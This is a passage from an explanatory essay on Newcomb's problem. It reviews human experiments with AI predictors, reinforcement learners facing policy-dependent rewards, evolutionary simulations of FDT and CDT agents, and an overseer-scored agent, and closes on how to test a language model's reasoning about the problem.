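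In that study of 200 participants, 41% took one box when they thought an AI had predicted them, compared with 26% when a picker wheel had decided. In the second study, of 601 participants, the figures were 45% and 15%. Some participants in the second study first had a short conversation with a chatbot instructed to make them feel understood and predicted. The conversation made no significant difference, and 42% of these participants took one box.

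Many people give EDT's answer more often when they think somebody has foreseen their choice. It is less clear that they reason as EDT does, because the prizes were close in value. The small prize was a third of the large one, so EDT recommends taking one box only if the prediction difference exceeds one third. If the predictor is equally accurate about both choices, its accuracy must be above 66.7% for EDT to recommend one box.

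Participants in the second study estimated how often the AI would match their choice, after choosing but before they saw the result. Their average estimates were 62.1% without the conversation and 62.9% with it. At 62.5% accuracy:

- V(one box) = 0.625 × $3 ≈ $1.88
- V(two boxes) = 0.375 × $3 + $1 ≈ $2.13

A participant with average beliefs should therefore have taken both boxes under EDT as well as CDT. Some participants presumably had more confidence in the AI, and taking one box may have been right for them under EDT. But if people were following EDT, one-boxers should have been more confident in the AI than two-boxers, and the two groups gave similar estimates.

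Naito and Shirado think that one-boxing requires a tendency to act as one expects to act, as well as confidence in the predictor. In their statistical model, choices are a mixture of causal and evidential reasoning, and the effect comes from a shift towards evidential reasoning. The participants' explanations offer some support for this, since one-boxers often referred to the prediction, while two-boxers more often described their choice as independent of it. Such explanations are more direct evidence of how people reason than their choices are, although people can invent reasons afterwards. Some one-boxing probably had nothing to do with evidence, since 15% to 26% of people gave up the dollar even when a random device had filled the box, which neither theory recommends.

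The third study used scenarios closer to ordinary life. In one, a phone company has already decided whether to give a customer a discounted plan, based on a prediction of whether she will use little data. She can now claim a coupon for free extra data or let it expire. Across three scenarios, people chose the equivalent of taking one box 11% of the time when there was no prediction, 27% when an AI had made one and 37% when a human expert had.

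The company relies on the customer's past usage and characteristics such as her age. If she knows how it uses them, EDT recommends claiming the coupon, because she is in the same position as the agent who knows her own eye color.

In the fourth study, 201 people chose five times and saw the result after each choice. The AI always predicted one box for about half of them and always predicted two for the others, so its prediction difference was zero in both groups. In the first group, the share of people taking one box stayed roughly constant. Those who took one box found $3 every time, and they could have discovered that the money would be there anyway only by taking both. In the second group, anyone who took one box got nothing, and the share taking one box fell to 31% by the last round. This was still about twice the share who had taken one box against a random device in the second study.

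As people changed their choices, the AI's overall hit rate rose from 51% to 59%, although its predictions never changed. Someone who saw only the hit rate might conclude that the AI was learning to predict people.

Researchers can actually predict such choices to some extent. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* describes an experiment in which participants' mouse movements, both while they read about the task and while they decided, helped researchers predict their decisions in advance with 73% accuracy. If the participants divided evenly between the two choices, the prediction difference would be 0.46, but if 73% of them made the same choice, it could have been zero. A participant may also be unaware of what her mouse movements reveal, and then Eells's appeal to self-knowledge would not remove the correlation.

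### When the reward depends on the policy

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts, receives numerical rewards and gradually favors the acts that have earned the highest rewards. The usual theory assumes that the reward depends on the situation and the act. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study what happens when the reward also depends on the program's policy in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021).

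One of their examples is a self-driving car. Suppose its designers pick a careful or an aggressive driving style at random each day, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving may do well in this test, because the car has fewer accidents and loses only a little time. But if the designers sell thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that they can cut in front of them, and careful driving will become less valuable than it was in the test.

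Their version of Newcomb's problem works in the same way. The program takes one box with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p. A full box pays 10, and taking both boxes always adds 5. The average reward is therefore 10p after taking one box and 10p + 5 after taking both. Over many rounds, the program averages:

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of taking one box | Average after one box | Average after both | Overall average |
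|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |

A *value-based* learner estimates the reward that follows each act and increasingly chooses the act with the higher estimate. At any given p, taking both boxes gives a reward 5 higher, so the learner comes to do it more often. This lowers p, which lowers the rewards for both acts. The learner's average reward moves towards 5 per round, although it would get 10 if it always took one box.

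Bell and colleagues prove more generally that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose only the acts it estimates to be best, it can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy. A policy is ratifiable if every act it selects is the best act available to a program with that policy. This resembles Jeffrey's test, with the policy in place of the decision. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. A learner that stopped experimenting too early could keep taking only one box, because it would have no accurate estimate of what it gets by taking both.

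The learner compares averages without any information about causes, much as naive EDT does, yet it ends up taking both boxes. It does so because the predictor foresees only its policy, and given that policy, the act on any one round is no evidence about what the box contains. If the predictor instead foresaw each act with a fixed accuracy of 99%, full boxes would usually accompany one-boxing, and the same learner would come to take one box. Bell and colleagues consider their policy-predicting version more realistic for AI, since someone with a program's code may be able to work out its probabilities without knowing which act it will pick on a given occasion.

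Programs can avoid the loss by recording the value of whole policies. According to Bell and colleagues, earlier work usually shows that such learners come to follow the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. They therefore learn to act in line with policy-level EDT by trial and error, without reasoning about evidence.

*Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a broader class of environments that can run a copy of the program to determine how it would behave in any hypothetical situation. One-boxing is optimal in this setting too. A causal theorist can accept this, because "optimal" means only that the policy earns the highest average reward.

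Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability one half, which is also the best policy. A learner that almost always chooses the act with the higher estimate can't randomize evenly, so it can't settle on this policy. Bell and colleagues also simulated learners that mix their acts, choosing better ones more often. They used a version of the problem where meeting Death in Aleppo is less bad than meeting him in Damascus. These learners reliably settled on the best policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

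### A population of decision theorists

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) wanted to settle by experiment whether people who act as FDT recommends do better. His simulated agents competed instead of learning. In each generation, those with higher winnings were more likely to reproduce, and those with lower winnings were more likely to die. He compared FDT with CDT and left out EDT because of its "problems and unpopularity".

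In Topper's transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the large prize was 10,000, the small one was 1,000, and the predictor was 99% accurate. An FDT agent leaves the small prize when she sees both boxes full, but takes it when the other box is empty. She averages 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910. A CDT agent takes everything she sees and averages 0.01 × 11,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 1,100. Topper began with 3,000 agents, divided equally between the theories, and FDT had taken over the population within 100 generations.

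Topper then chose the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at random, with the accuracy always above one half. FDT quickly took over in three of the first six runs. It doesn't always take over, because leaving the small prize earns more on average only when (2a − 1) × large prize > a × small prize, where a is the accuracy. With prizes and accuracies drawn as he drew them, this is true about 61% of the time. Otherwise FDT agents take both boxes as well, and neither theory has an advantage.

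He also ran a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent got a signal about its opponent's type. FDT agents cooperated when the signal was reliable enough and indicated another FDT agent, while CDT agents always defected. At 90% reliability, with equal numbers of FDT agents, CDT agents and unconditional cooperators, the expected payoffs per game were 6.8 for FDT agents, 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for cooperators. When the signal was right no more than 60% of the time, FDT agents also always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents, but at about 65% they began to take over.

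An EDT agent would probably have fared differently in the two games. An EDT agent who sees two full boxes takes both, so she would have done as badly as a CDT agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, she would have had a reason to cooperate with an opponent who was probably another EDT agent, because her choice would be evidence of the opponent's.

The simulation can't settle which theory is rational, because its reproduction rule already compares agents by what they win over many predictions. This is similar to Greene's comparison of theories as if they were drugs, and causal theorists already accept that FDT agents win more by this measure.

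### A predictor of adjustable accuracy

The infra-Bayesian program described by Aryal and colleagues compares whole policies, so it avoids the value-based learner's mistake. In their 2026 test, the transparent box contains $1 and the opaque box contains $10 if the predictor expects one-boxing. The program takes one box with probability p. A predictor with accuracy α, which can be anything from 0.5 to 1, reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

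p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

A perfect predictor (α = 1) therefore predicts one-boxing with probability p, the program's own rate of one-boxing. At α = 0.5 the formula gives one half for every p, so the prediction carries no information about the policy.

The program receives $10 whenever the predictor expects one-boxing, plus $1 whenever it takes both boxes. Its average reward is:

10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p) = 11 − 10α + p(20α − 11)

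Raising p increases this amount if α is above 0.55 and decreases it if α is below 0.55. (This is the slope condition again, with a price ratio of one tenth.) The best policy is therefore always to take one box above that accuracy and always to take both below it:

| Accuracy α | Always takes one box | Always takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.6 | $6.00 | $5.00 |
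| 0.8 | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

Aryal and colleagues averaged the program's results over 1,000 episodes at different levels of predictor accuracy. The program consistently chose the best policy and received the corresponding reward. When the predictor's accuracy is exactly 0.55, every policy is equally good.

The test confirms that the program works as intended but involves no learning. The program has the complete table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, and its observations don't change the information it uses to choose. Infra-Bayesianism's worst-case rule also makes no difference here, because there is no uncertainty about what kind of predictor the program faces. Any program that calculated the average reward of each policy would get the same results.

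This makes it hard to accept Aryal and colleagues' conclusion that their program takes one box "for the correct reason", whereas EDT does so "for a different reason" because it fails to model the causal structure. The experiment measures how often the program takes one box and what it receives, and policy-level EDT would give the same figures. Showing that the program's reasons are better would require a problem in which it and policy-level EDT choose differently, such as one where a policy is correlated with a trait that it doesn't influence.

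### Rewards from an overseer

A program may also take one box because somebody else's decision theory determines its rewards. Oesterheld (2019) examines an agent whose only goal is a high score from an overseer. The agent uses one decision theory to choose the act that will earn the best score, and the overseer uses another to calculate the expected utility of that act. Either theory can describe the agent's behavior, depending on the situation.

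Suppose the overseer follows EDT, hasn't seen inside the opaque box and scores each act by its expected utility. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing scores 990,000 and two-boxing scores 11,000. A program that reasons as CDT does will take one box, because doing so causes the higher score. It acts as EDT recommends without having to treat its choice as evidence of anything. If the overseer looks in the box first and scores the program by the money it actually takes, the same program will take both boxes.

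The same problem arises with a language model that recommends one box. Its training text may include philosophers' arguments for both answers, and its developers may have rewarded the answers that human raters preferred. The model could be repeating an argument, working through the probabilities or giving the kind of answer that raters liked. Changing the predictor's accuracy and the prizes would help distinguish these possibilities, since a model that only repeats a familiar answer may keep recommending one box after the prediction difference has fallen below the threshold. A model that switched to two boxes at the threshold might still be following policy-level EDT or FDT, so researchers would also have to ask it about the termite letter and the transparent boxes.
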